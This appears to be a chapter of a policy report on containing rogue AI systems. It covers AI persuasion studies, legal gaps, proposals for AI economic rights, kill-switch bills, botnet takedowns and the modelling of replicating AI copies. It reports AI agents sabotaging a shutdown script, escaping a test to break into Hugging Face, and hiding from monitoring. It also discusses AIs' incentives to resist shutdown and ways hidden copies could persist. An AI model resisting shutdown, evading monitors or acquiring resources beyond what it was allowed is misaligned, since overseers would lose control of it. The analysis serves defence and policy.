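Refusal is a less dependable defence if AI systems are more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first published June 2026).

Three of the experiments measured opinions. Participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and got about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters did. Its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human, so the advantage probably came from how much information the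 AI could supply.

In the final experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to a chatbot about an unrelated topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per participant and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

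A rogue system would earn little this way. The median conversation took ten minutes, so an agent holding one at a time could hold 144 a day. At $1.30 to the pound, it would raise about $40 a day, less than the $48 it costs to run a copy for a day in the earlier growth example. An agent could talk to many people at once, but it would first have to find them. The participants were also giving away a bonus they had just received, to a charity they had probably heard of. They might give less from their savings or to an unknown cause.

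The effects also faded. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The average change of opinion from talking to the AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading may not matter if a system needs only a single approval or bank transfer, but keeping allies would probably take repeated contact.

False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart, which is worrying for anyone relying on human judgement. An organisation would be safer requiring a second person to approve large payments, using information that the first person's correspondent didn't supply.

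### Willing supporters

Some people would help an AI system because they liked it or believed in it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. There is no good evidence that GPT-4o organised the protests. Its users were attached to it and had a legitimate complaint.

A committed supporter of a rogue AI system is harder to stop than a hired helper. Supporters can register a company, open an account and rent a server under their own names, and making each step harder may not deter them. They may also keep quiet if the police question them. But supporters, unlike servers, can change their minds, so a system that depends on a few of them is vulnerable. Offering immunity to helpers who come forward early could be effective.

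### Fraud, lobbying and political donations

Most of the laws that would apply here punish people or companies for their own actions. American wire fraud law sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for using electronic communications in a scheme to get money by deception. It would cover a helper who knowingly took part, including one who deliberately avoided learning the truth. A helper who was deceived hasn't committed the crime, because they had no intent to defraud. Someone who released an AI agent to do honest work probably hasn't either, though victims could sue them for negligence.

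Conspiracy charges might fail if the helper dealt only with software, because they normally require an agreement between at least two people. Prosecutors could still charge the helper with the fraud itself, or with money laundering. Helping a rogue AI system is not a federal crime in its own right. A narrow offence of knowingly keeping one running after an official warning would fill that gap.

American lobbying law has a more specific gap. The Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a lobbyist as an individual paid by a client, so if a company's software wrote to members of Congress itself, there might be no lobbyist to register. If the company hired a lobbying firm instead, the firm would have to register and name its client once the fees passed a small threshold, but the public might learn only the name of a shell company.

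US federal law bans corporations from donating directly to candidates and anyone from donating in another person's name, so supporters paid by a rogue system to donate for it would be breaking the law. But a domestic company can give unlimited amounts to a super PAC, a group that campaigns independently of candidates. The super PAC reports the company's name, but since March 2025 the company hasn't had to tell FinCEN who controls it. In Britain, parties can take donations over £500 only from certain donors, including voters on the electoral register and companies that are registered and do business there. A shell company with some genuine trade might qualify.

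A good fix would be to require any company that makes a large political donation to name the human who decided on it. This would also make it harder for foreign governments and billionaires to donate secretly through companies, so legislators could support it even if they don't believe rogue AI is a threat.

### The case for giving AI systems economic rights

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think that denying AI systems legal standing makes them more dangerous. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue for giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm.

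They start from AI systems with three features: goals that conflict with ours, the ability to plan strategically, and at least moderate power to act in the world. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property, and the developer will want to retrain it or turn it off. The system therefore has a reason to resist, which gives humans a stronger reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game with illustrative payoffs:

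| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

They argue that promising not to switch AIs off doesn't reliably solve the problem. Keeping such a promise would leave humans worse off, so AIs would expect them to break it. The promise also works only for some payoffs. If a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs. Humans would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone, so they wouldn't stick to the arrangement.

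Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power. A court can enforce that sale, but it could not enforce a treaty against wiping out humanity because the court itself might not survive a breach. In the model, each side gains 3 from each sale, so after 1,667 sales each has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. Contracts would be worthless if anyone could confiscate the proceeds or destroy the seller, so the AI also needs property rights and the right to sue.

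The argument depends on humans continuing to have something to sell, which Salib and Goldstein support by appealing to comparative advantage. If an AI can earn $1,000 an hour from research and a chore would take it an hour, it gains by paying a person $200 to do the chore, even if the person takes all day. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights would do little good if humans lost this advantage.

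They also cite evidence from human affairs. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea that trade can reduce conflict, but none of those people could copy themselves or expected soon to be far more capable than their trading partners.

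### Objections to economic rights

The arithmetic is more fragile than it looks. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting future gains for less, and say that including it would in general just mean more rounds of trade. But suppose there is a probability *p* that trade survives from one sale to the next. The expected gain from trading is then

3 / (1 − p)

which exceeds 5,000 only if the chance of a breakdown is below 0.06% per sale. With one sale a day, that is about 20% a year. An AI that thought its developer was more likely than that to replace it within the year would do better to attack, however many sales it hoped to make. If each sale were worth 30 instead of 3, it could tolerate a risk of about 89% a year. So the conclusion depends on how valuable trade is compared with an attack, and nobody knows that.

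Both sides attacking also remains a stable outcome in the final version of the game, because neither wants to keep trading if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and suggest that granting AI systems rights would signal that humans intend to cooperate.

The most serious objection is that these rights would let an AI build power lawfully. It could spend years acquiring servers and companies and hiring lawyers under the courts' protection, and banks would have no grounds to freeze its accounts. By the time it turned hostile, an attack might be far more likely to succeed than at the start, so it would have more reason to try one.

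Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI able to win would attack only if it expected to gain more than by continuing to trade. They would also attach duties to the rights, so that an AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous to humans would lose legal protection for its contracts and property. A fine can deter an AI only if it has something to lose, such as savings. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs rights to copy themselves without oversight, to improve themselves or to keep their activities private.

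These conditions make the proposal much safer, but they depend on enforcement. Somebody has to notice that an AI is misusing its wealth and be strong enough to take it away. Both become harder as the AI gets richer. The AI also has to trust that courts won't confiscate its property while it behaves well.

Another worry is that giving AIs rights would make it illegal to switch them off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights needn't be absolute, and that courts could balance an AI's rights against human safety, as they do when human rights conflict. It claims an off-switch would be at least as safe and feasible under such a system as it is now. This is reasonable if a court can hear the case after the shutdown. OpenAI's agents needed less than a day to gain administrator access at Hugging Face, so waiting for a hearing before a shutdown could easily take too long.

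*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI should have an inalienable right to own its parameters and the computing power it needs to exist. One objection is that a superintelligent system might take these rights and then turn on humans. The paper replies that the arrangement would also protect AI systems from one another, but this might not persuade a population of copies that trusted each other. A government that honoured the right also couldn't seize the servers of a system that turned hostile.

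Salib and Goldstein's more limited version is easier to combine with resource denial. A government could let AI systems own property and make contracts if they stayed registered, open to inspection and within a limit on copies, and continue to deny resources to the rest. This might give some systems a reason to stay within the law. But it would work only on an AI with lasting goals that money would advance, and the agents in the July incidents seem to have been trying to do little more than finish their tests.

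## Emergency powers and removing a system that has spread

Officials can shut down an AI system before holding a hearing only if they have the power to order the shutdown. No American law clearly gives the government this power, so in June 2026 it used export controls instead. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

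Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* adds that the order extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees and cut off British users without warning. The government can therefore already take a commercial model away from its customers. But export controls restrict who may use a technology, not whether it runs. Anthropic's American staff could have kept using both models, so an order like this wouldn't stop a rogue system inside the company.

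### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, a purpose-made emergency power.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power costing more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company has duties only if it operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A new company that spent $1 billion training its first model would stay outside the bill until the year after its sales reached $500 million. But DHS would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year afterwards, so it could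 close such gaps.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end all access to it, and suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

DHS could issue an order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. An incident counts if a system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, or does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, also counts. One example in the bill is a system that obtains its own parameters without permission.

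The bill would let DHS act only after an incident has happened. Some of its supporters describe a broader power to act on a credible risk of catastrophe. But several of the bill's triggers require no damage, so DHS could act early if it found out in time.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. DHS must consider a graded scheme in which a company might slow the model down, disable one of its abilities, suspend it or shut it down completely. The company might also move dependent customers to an earlier version, which would matter to a hospital or power company that had built the model into its systems. The company must preserve the model's parameters and records for investigators, and CISA must check that the company has obeyed the order.

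Under the bill, a company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. At the maximum penalty, 25 days of defiance would cost a company that earned $500 million a year from its models a full year of that revenue. But a company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, so paying the penalty would be cheaper than shutting down. Against a very large company, the Attorney General's power to ask a court to enforce the order would probably be more effective than the penalty.

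Representative Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. After that, someone would have to reintroduce it, though it might do better in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership in January. Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, also wants developers to have a kill switch in place, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

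### A model on its developer's computers, and one that isn't

The bill is well suited to a case in which a company's most popular model starts hiding some of its actions from the company's monitoring. Every customer's request passes through servers the company controls, so DHS knows whom to order and the company can comply. The company could first disable the model's ability to run code, then stop the model altogether if the problem continued.

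The 15-day reporting deadline is too long, though. If the model had already placed copies elsewhere and their number grew by 10% a day, as in the earlier example, there could be more than four times as many by the time DHS heard about them. A 24-hour deadline, like the one the EU sets for reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting, would make more sense.

If copies of Qwen3.6-27B, the small open-weight model from Palisade's tests, were running on rented servers and gaming computers with no operator, the bill would give DHS no one to order. Developing a model this small probably cost far less than $100 million, and nobody would be selling access to these copies or have earned $500 million from them. DHS could lower the thresholds, and the bill tells it to consider how developers make their models' parameters available. But a new definition wouldn't give a developer any control over files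 that other people had already downloaded.

A stolen copy of a large commercial model would fall between these two cases. Its developer would be covered, but could shut down every copy it controlled and confirm having done so while the stolen one kept running. The developer could help investigators recognise the stolen copy, but the investigators would have to find it themselves.

The bill seems designed for the first case. Lieu pointed to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" when he argued in August that Congress should pass it that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

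### The exclusion for tests

None of the triggers apply during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Testers try to provoke models into resisting shutdown or deceiving their monitors, and companies might run fewer of these tests if provoking such behavior could lead to a shutdown order.

But the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover such an incident. In their announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu and Moran say the bill addresses the break-in.

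The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's production servers were not part of one, so DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents got out. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on test tasks, and that "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, doesn't have to take place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could also argue that the bill doesn't cover a model it had never offered to customers.

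Congress could fix this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects a computer or person outside the test without permission. It could also say explicitly that a covered company's duties extend to its unreleased models. Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so excluding these models would leave a serious gap.

### Would the switch work?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the government would be very unlikely to use the bill's powers quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he also argues that companies might do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety, that American developers could fall behind Chinese ones, and that officials could abuse the power. According to the article, critics raised similar worries in 2010 about a proposed "internet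 kill switch", which its supporters abandoned.

An emergency power to order a company to stop an attack can be too slow, because an official can't use it until someone has traced the attack to that company. OpenAI took more than a week to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. The power would be more useful against a model that kept misbehaving for weeks, or a company that refused to act.

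The worry about abuse also has some basis in the text. A goal that the developer "didn't intend" could cover anything from an attempted escape to a shopping agent that overspends, so DHS would have a lot of discretion. A company can ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if DHS doesn't answer within five days. The company can then go to a federal appeals court. Making orders expire after a week unless a judge extended them would limit the damage from bad orders without slowing DHS's response.

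Thierer's point about competition is weaker. The bill doesn't restrict what companies may build, and being able to turn off a model on their own servers shouldn't cost them much. The sponsors' allies argue it would even help sales. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, says in Lieu's announcement that "brakes are the reason cars go fast".

Reason also reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face incident. However, the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so drafting must have started before the disclosure.

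Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, isn't convinced that a kill switch would work reliably. A 2025 test by Palisade gives his doubt some support. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, even though it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. The script was a file the model could edit. Cutting the power from outside is much harder to sabotage, but the company still has to know which machines to turn off, and OpenAI at first missed one version of its research models in July.

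The sponsors' case holds even if the switch is imperfect. No federal law requires a company to have one, and the June order was a clumsy substitute. A legal duty would at least force companies to find out in advance whether their switch works, particularly if CISA required regular drills, which the bill doesn't mention.

### Britain's proposal for data centres

In June 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), which would allow regulations that let a minister order the emergency shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system in one. The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the amendment, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The amendment's backers included Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs.

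The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach of important computer systems, and that the breach posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. Breaking these rules would be a crime. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order. If officials closed a data centre by force, its operator could ask the High Court for compensation.

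If a developer has lost control of a system, the data centre running it is a better target than the developer. An order to the data centre could stop a stolen or open-weight model, as long as it was running in Britain. But the amendment covers AI systems "used or deployed by a data centre", which it defines as systems made available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A rogue system that rented a server and worked only for itself wouldn't be available to anyone, so a minister might have no power over it. Adding a few words to the definition would fix this.

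Shutting down a whole data centre could do more harm than the rogue system. If 41 of its 5,000 servers were running rogue agents, a shutdown order would also cut off the honest customers on the other 4,959. Records of who rents each server make an emergency power much less destructive, because they help the operator identify which servers to turn off.

The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar amendment in the House of Lords in September. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026), its spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is true, but a country that can't stop a rogue system abroad may still want to stop copies on servers within its borders from attacking its hospitals.

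According to Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026), critics of a proposed British off switch for AI object that some attacks by AI agents took months to detect and were largely over by then. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told reporters that off switches were better than nothing but that British politicians should focus on persuading the United States to regulate. He warns in Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) that a switch in one country wouldn't protect it from systems built in another.

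In October, the government tabled a narrower amendment to the same bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing more of them. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a government clause from the same month that would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspections might reveal a problem sooner, which would partly answer the critics' point about late detection.

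The European Union already has a power closer to the American proposal. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and to fine a provider that doesn't comply. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026, Oregon's governor ordered officials to consider a kill switch for certain AI systems that the state buys, MeriTalk reports. Each of these measures depends on a company still controlling the system.

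### What happened to three botnets

If copies of a rogue system spread to other people's computers, removing them would be like removing a botnet. Police and security companies have tried to remove botnets many times, and the results have varied widely.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Each day, infected machines calculated a new list of web addresses and checked them for instructions, so defenders had to secure those addresses before the worm's operators could use them. Microsoft, security researchers and the organisations that run the internet's address system formed a working group in early 2009. When a new version began generating 50,000 addresses a day, the group blocked or registered addresses across more than 100 top-level domains, including national ones. This largely cut the infected machines off from the operators, who eventually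 abandoned them.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million computers were still infected with Conficker six years later. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference, and people were removing Conficker even more slowly than they were replacing old Windows XP machines. If the number of infected machines fell from about 6 million to 1 million over those six years, fewer than one in a thousand disappeared each day on average. In the growth condition, that would be a removal rate *s* below 0.1% a day, which even a very slow replicator could outgrow.

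Police had much more success against Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to break into companies and install other malicious programs. After an investigation of about two years, authorities in eight countries seized its servers in January 2021. They then used those servers to send infected computers an update that deleted Emotet on 25 April, 88 days after the seizure. The US Justice Department had counted more than 1.6 million infected computers in the ten months before the seizure.

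Emotet was back by mid-November, less than ten months after its operators lost their servers. They rebuilt it with the help of another botnet, and they had the money to do so. British investigators found that the group had moved $10.5 million through a single cryptocurrency platform in two years and spent almost $500,000 on its infrastructure. If a takedown leaves the operators' savings untouched, they can use the money to rebuild.

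Versions of the Mirai malware kept spreading after its creators were caught. Mirai infected about 600,000 cameras, routers and other devices at its peak in late 2016, and one of its creators published the code that autumn. The three men responsible pleaded guilty in the United States in December 2017. By then other people were running their own versions, and descendants of Mirai are still infecting devices. Restarting a device deletes Mirai from its memory, but the device can be reinfected within minutes if the owner hasn't changed the password.

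A rogue AI system could combine the worst features of all three. It might have savings, as Emotet's operators did, and run on neglected machines like those on which Conficker persisted. If its model is open-weight, anyone can start it again, as with Mirai's code. It might also have no central servers through which police could send a deletion command, in which case they would have to enter each machine separately. This is sometimes legal. A court allowed the FBI to remotely delete the malicious software behind the Chinese state hackers' router botnet, but the FBI would need other countries' permission to do the same abroad.

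AI systems are harder to hide than ordinary malware because they need much more computing power. The Conficker worm could run unnoticed on an office computer for years. An agent that uses all of a graphics card's memory slows the owner's games and raises the electricity bill, so the owner is more likely to look for the cause.

### RAND's last resorts

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, considered what governments could do if a hostile AI had spread around the world and ordinary methods had failed. His *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines high-altitude nuclear explosions, a global internet shutdown, and software designed to fight the AI.

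A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. Covering the United States alone with a strong enough pulse could take dozens of explosions, and it is uncertain how much modern computer equipment they would destroy. The explosions would also cut off electricity to hospitals, water pumps and food storage, and another nuclear power might mistake them for an attack. Using them would make sense only if the alternative were worse than losing most of a continent's infrastructure.

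Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people directly, but there is no single switch for it. Governments could interfere with the systems that route traffic and look up addresses, or physically disconnect cables and exchanges. But they would need many network operators to cooperate, and engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail. A shutdown would also disrupt payments, supply chains, emergency services and the communications of the people trying to find the AI.

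An internet shutdown also wouldn't delete the AI system's copies. They couldn't earn money or spread while offline, but they could keep running on local machines. A copy on a server with rent paid 30 days in advance would survive a three-week outage, and one on a hijacked computer would survive as long as the computer had power. Governments would have to use the outage to inspect machines, and nobody has a plan for inspecting hundreds of millions of them in three weeks.

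The remaining option is to release software that spreads through networks on its own. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", which would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and more capable AI systems that would hunt it down. The more capable systems could be precise, but they would need many of the abilities that made the rogue AI dangerous, and their makers might lose control of them too.

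Vermeer concludes, reasonably, that none of these options is good and that governments should plan and coordinate more before they need one. His scenario is also extreme, and a government that used these methods against a few thousand agents committing fraud would do far more damage than the agents would.

### Removing every copy, or keeping them few

People who expect rogue AI to spread have argued for years about whether a determined global effort could get rid of it. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, that the arrival of AI systems able to copy themselves and adapt would be a point of no return. They didn't expect the first such systems to kill everyone, but they feared the generations that would follow.

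A critic in the comments replied that these systems would have to earn money and constantly evade human attempts to find them, while keeping up with AI companies that had far more computing power. On this view, a system about as capable as a person would be in hiding, with a shrinking share of the world's resources. It could harm some people without threatening everyone else.

Segerie accepted that a determined defence would slow the systems down a lot. But he doubted that governments would mount one, because strict rules would also burden useful AI and there might not be a large enough warning beforehand. He also doubted that measures such as identity checks at cloud companies would remove every copy. If some copies hid on laptops with help from sympathetic humans, he thought people would have to live with them, as they do with an endemic virus.

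METR argues that rogue agents could probably hide most of their clusters, which is closer to Segerie's view. But this argument applies to a population of agents that has already learned to hide, and it leaves open what most governments could achieve with an all-out effort.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Segerie doubted that every copy could be removed, while his critic argued that the copies would stay weak, which could be true even if some survived forever.

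The growth condition can be extended to show the difference. Suppose that *H* copies are hidden so well that nobody ever finds them, and that every copy, hidden or not, pays for *b* new copies a day. The new copies run on ordinary rented servers, where defenders remove a share *s* of them each day. If *s* is larger than *b*, the number of exposed copies settles at

V = bH / (s − b)

With 100 hidden copies and *b* at 10%, the results are:

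| Share of exposed copies removed per day | Exposed copies in the long run |
|---|---|
| 12% | 500 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% | 100 |
| 30% | 50 |

Defenders in this example never remove every copy, however hard they work, but they can keep the whole population between 150 and 600. If each copy used a full H100, even 600 copies would have only 6% of the computing power that METR treated as dangerous. Raising the removal rate from 12% to 15% more than halves the exposed population, while raising it from 20% to 30% removes only another 50 copies. At that point, defenders would do better to look for the hidden copies or reduce their income.

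The defence has to continue, though, because the population would grow without limit again if governments lost interest and the removal rate fell below 10%. The hidden copies could also become more dangerous without becoming more numerous, for example by switching to a newer, better open-weight model, so a population of 150 that is harmless with today's models might be dangerous with those of 2029.

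A concerted effort against rogue systems of roughly human-level ability would probably keep their numbers low, provided that the countries with most of the data centres took part. Police already contain human cybercriminals of similar ability, though they have never eliminated cybercrime, and a rogue system needs more hardware than a human criminal does. Removing every copy is much less likely. With an open-weight model it may not even be a meaningful goal, because someone could start the system again from the published file.

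Either result depends on acting early. At 10% growth a day, ten copies of an AI system would become 10,000 in about 73 days. The investigation that brought down Emotet took roughly ten times as long.

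## International coordination and its gaps

Police brought down the Emotet botnet because authorities in eight countries acted together. A country acting alone can remove a rogue AI system from servers within its borders, but the system can rent a server abroad within minutes and keep defrauding people in that country.

In the growth example, each copy pays $48 a day for computing power. If one country clears the copies from its servers and they move to a country where computing power costs 10% more, the population's growth falls only from 10% a day to 8%.

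In the long run, the removal rate that matters is the one in the most lenient country with enough hardware, and a world average can hide this. Suppose that 1,000 copies of a rogue AI each pay for a tenth of a new copy a day, and that new copies run in the same country as the copies that paid for them. Of the original copies, 900 are in countries that remove 12% of copies a day, and 100 are in a country that removes only 3%. The average removal rate starts at 11.1%, which is higher than the 10% growth rate, and the population shrinks to about 930 over the first eleven days. But by day 60 there are about 6,000 copies, nearly all of them in the lenient country.

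### How complete the coverage has to be

Suppose the world has 10 million rentable accelerators (processors built for AI work, such as the H100) and that countries with identity checks host 95% of them. That leaves 500,000 outside the checks, fifty times the 10,000 that METR treated as a dangerous scale. The checks would have to cover more than 99.9% of accelerators to leave fewer than 10,000 outside.

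The real stock of AI chips is larger. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the chips sold so far had as much computing power as 15 million H100s, and that the total was growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach the equivalent of roughly 50 million H100s by the end of 2026.

| World stock, in H100s | Left over at 95% coverage | Coverage needed to leave 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 500,000 | 99.9% |
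| 15 million | 750,000 | 99.93% |
| 50 million | 2.5 million | 99.98% |

International coordination can still help, because a rogue system can't use most of the uncovered chips. Epoch's total includes chips that companies and governments keep for their own use. Other customers have already rented many of the rest, and some providers identify their customers even where no law requires it, to make sure they get paid. If 20% of the 500,000 chips are free at a given moment, and 5% of those belong to providers that accept anyone, the system can rent 5,000.

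Those percentages are invented, and they could change. A system with money can outbid other customers, and a country could attract business by not vetting customers. If the share of providers that accept anyone rose from 5% to 30%, the system could rent 30,000 chips. Governments should therefore focus more on how many chips an unvetted customer can rent than on the percentage of chips covered.

Coverage also depends heavily on the United States and China. In Epoch's 2025 data on AI supercomputers, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power and China about 15%. The data included only a fraction of the world's total, but if the proportions are roughly right, all other countries together could cover about a tenth of that total.

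### What the texts contain

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. One is that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Another forbids a system from taking actions that unduly increase its power and influence. Among the prominent international statements, this is the closest to a rule against acquiring resources, but "unduly" is so vague that a bank couldn't use the rule to decide whether to open an account. The red line on copying concerns ability, so by a strict reading some models had already crossed it in Palisade's tests.

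More than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asking governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. They left the choice of lines to governments, though the organisers gave self-replication as an example. With a few weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, has more legal force behind it. Companies that sign it must assess the risk of losing control of their most advanced models, and the code lists self-replication and power-seeking among possible sources of that risk. If a model's parameters leak, including through the model's own actions, the company must send a first report within five days. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the code is a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, which binds companies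 that put such models on the European market whether they sign or not. Neither the code nor the Act requires a cloud company to find out whether a customer is a rogue system.

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal to governments and companies. Its 22 initial signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents.

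The appeal calls on UN members only to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Such a threshold might never apply to a small open-weight model that had started paying for its own computing. Press accounts often describe the appeal more strongly, as a proposal for an international agency. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared the body he had in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

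Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, would like the body to be part of the UN but is open to other arrangements, so that nobody rejects it merely for being under the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. He was probably referring to the United States. That same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre (2026) notes in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

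France, Britain and Japan hadn't signed in September, but they joined a smaller group on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list. Developers that signed promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. Such a mechanism would have helped OpenAI in July, but the promise does not cover systems that have already escaped.

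The signatories also recognise the value of sharing information about control incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group that helped organise the 2025 call, said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

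| Text | Does it mention acquiring resources? | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Indirectly, as power-seeking; also replication | No |
| Call for red lines, 2025 | No; replication is one of the organisers' examples | No |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Indirectly, as power-seeking; also replication | Companies that sign; the AI Act behind it is law |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, 2026 | No | No |
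| Paris declaration, 2026 | No; it mentions loss of control | No |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Not in the announcements | A political promise, with no published duties |

So the only one of these with law behind it applies to developers, and none tells banks, exchanges or cloud companies to do anything.

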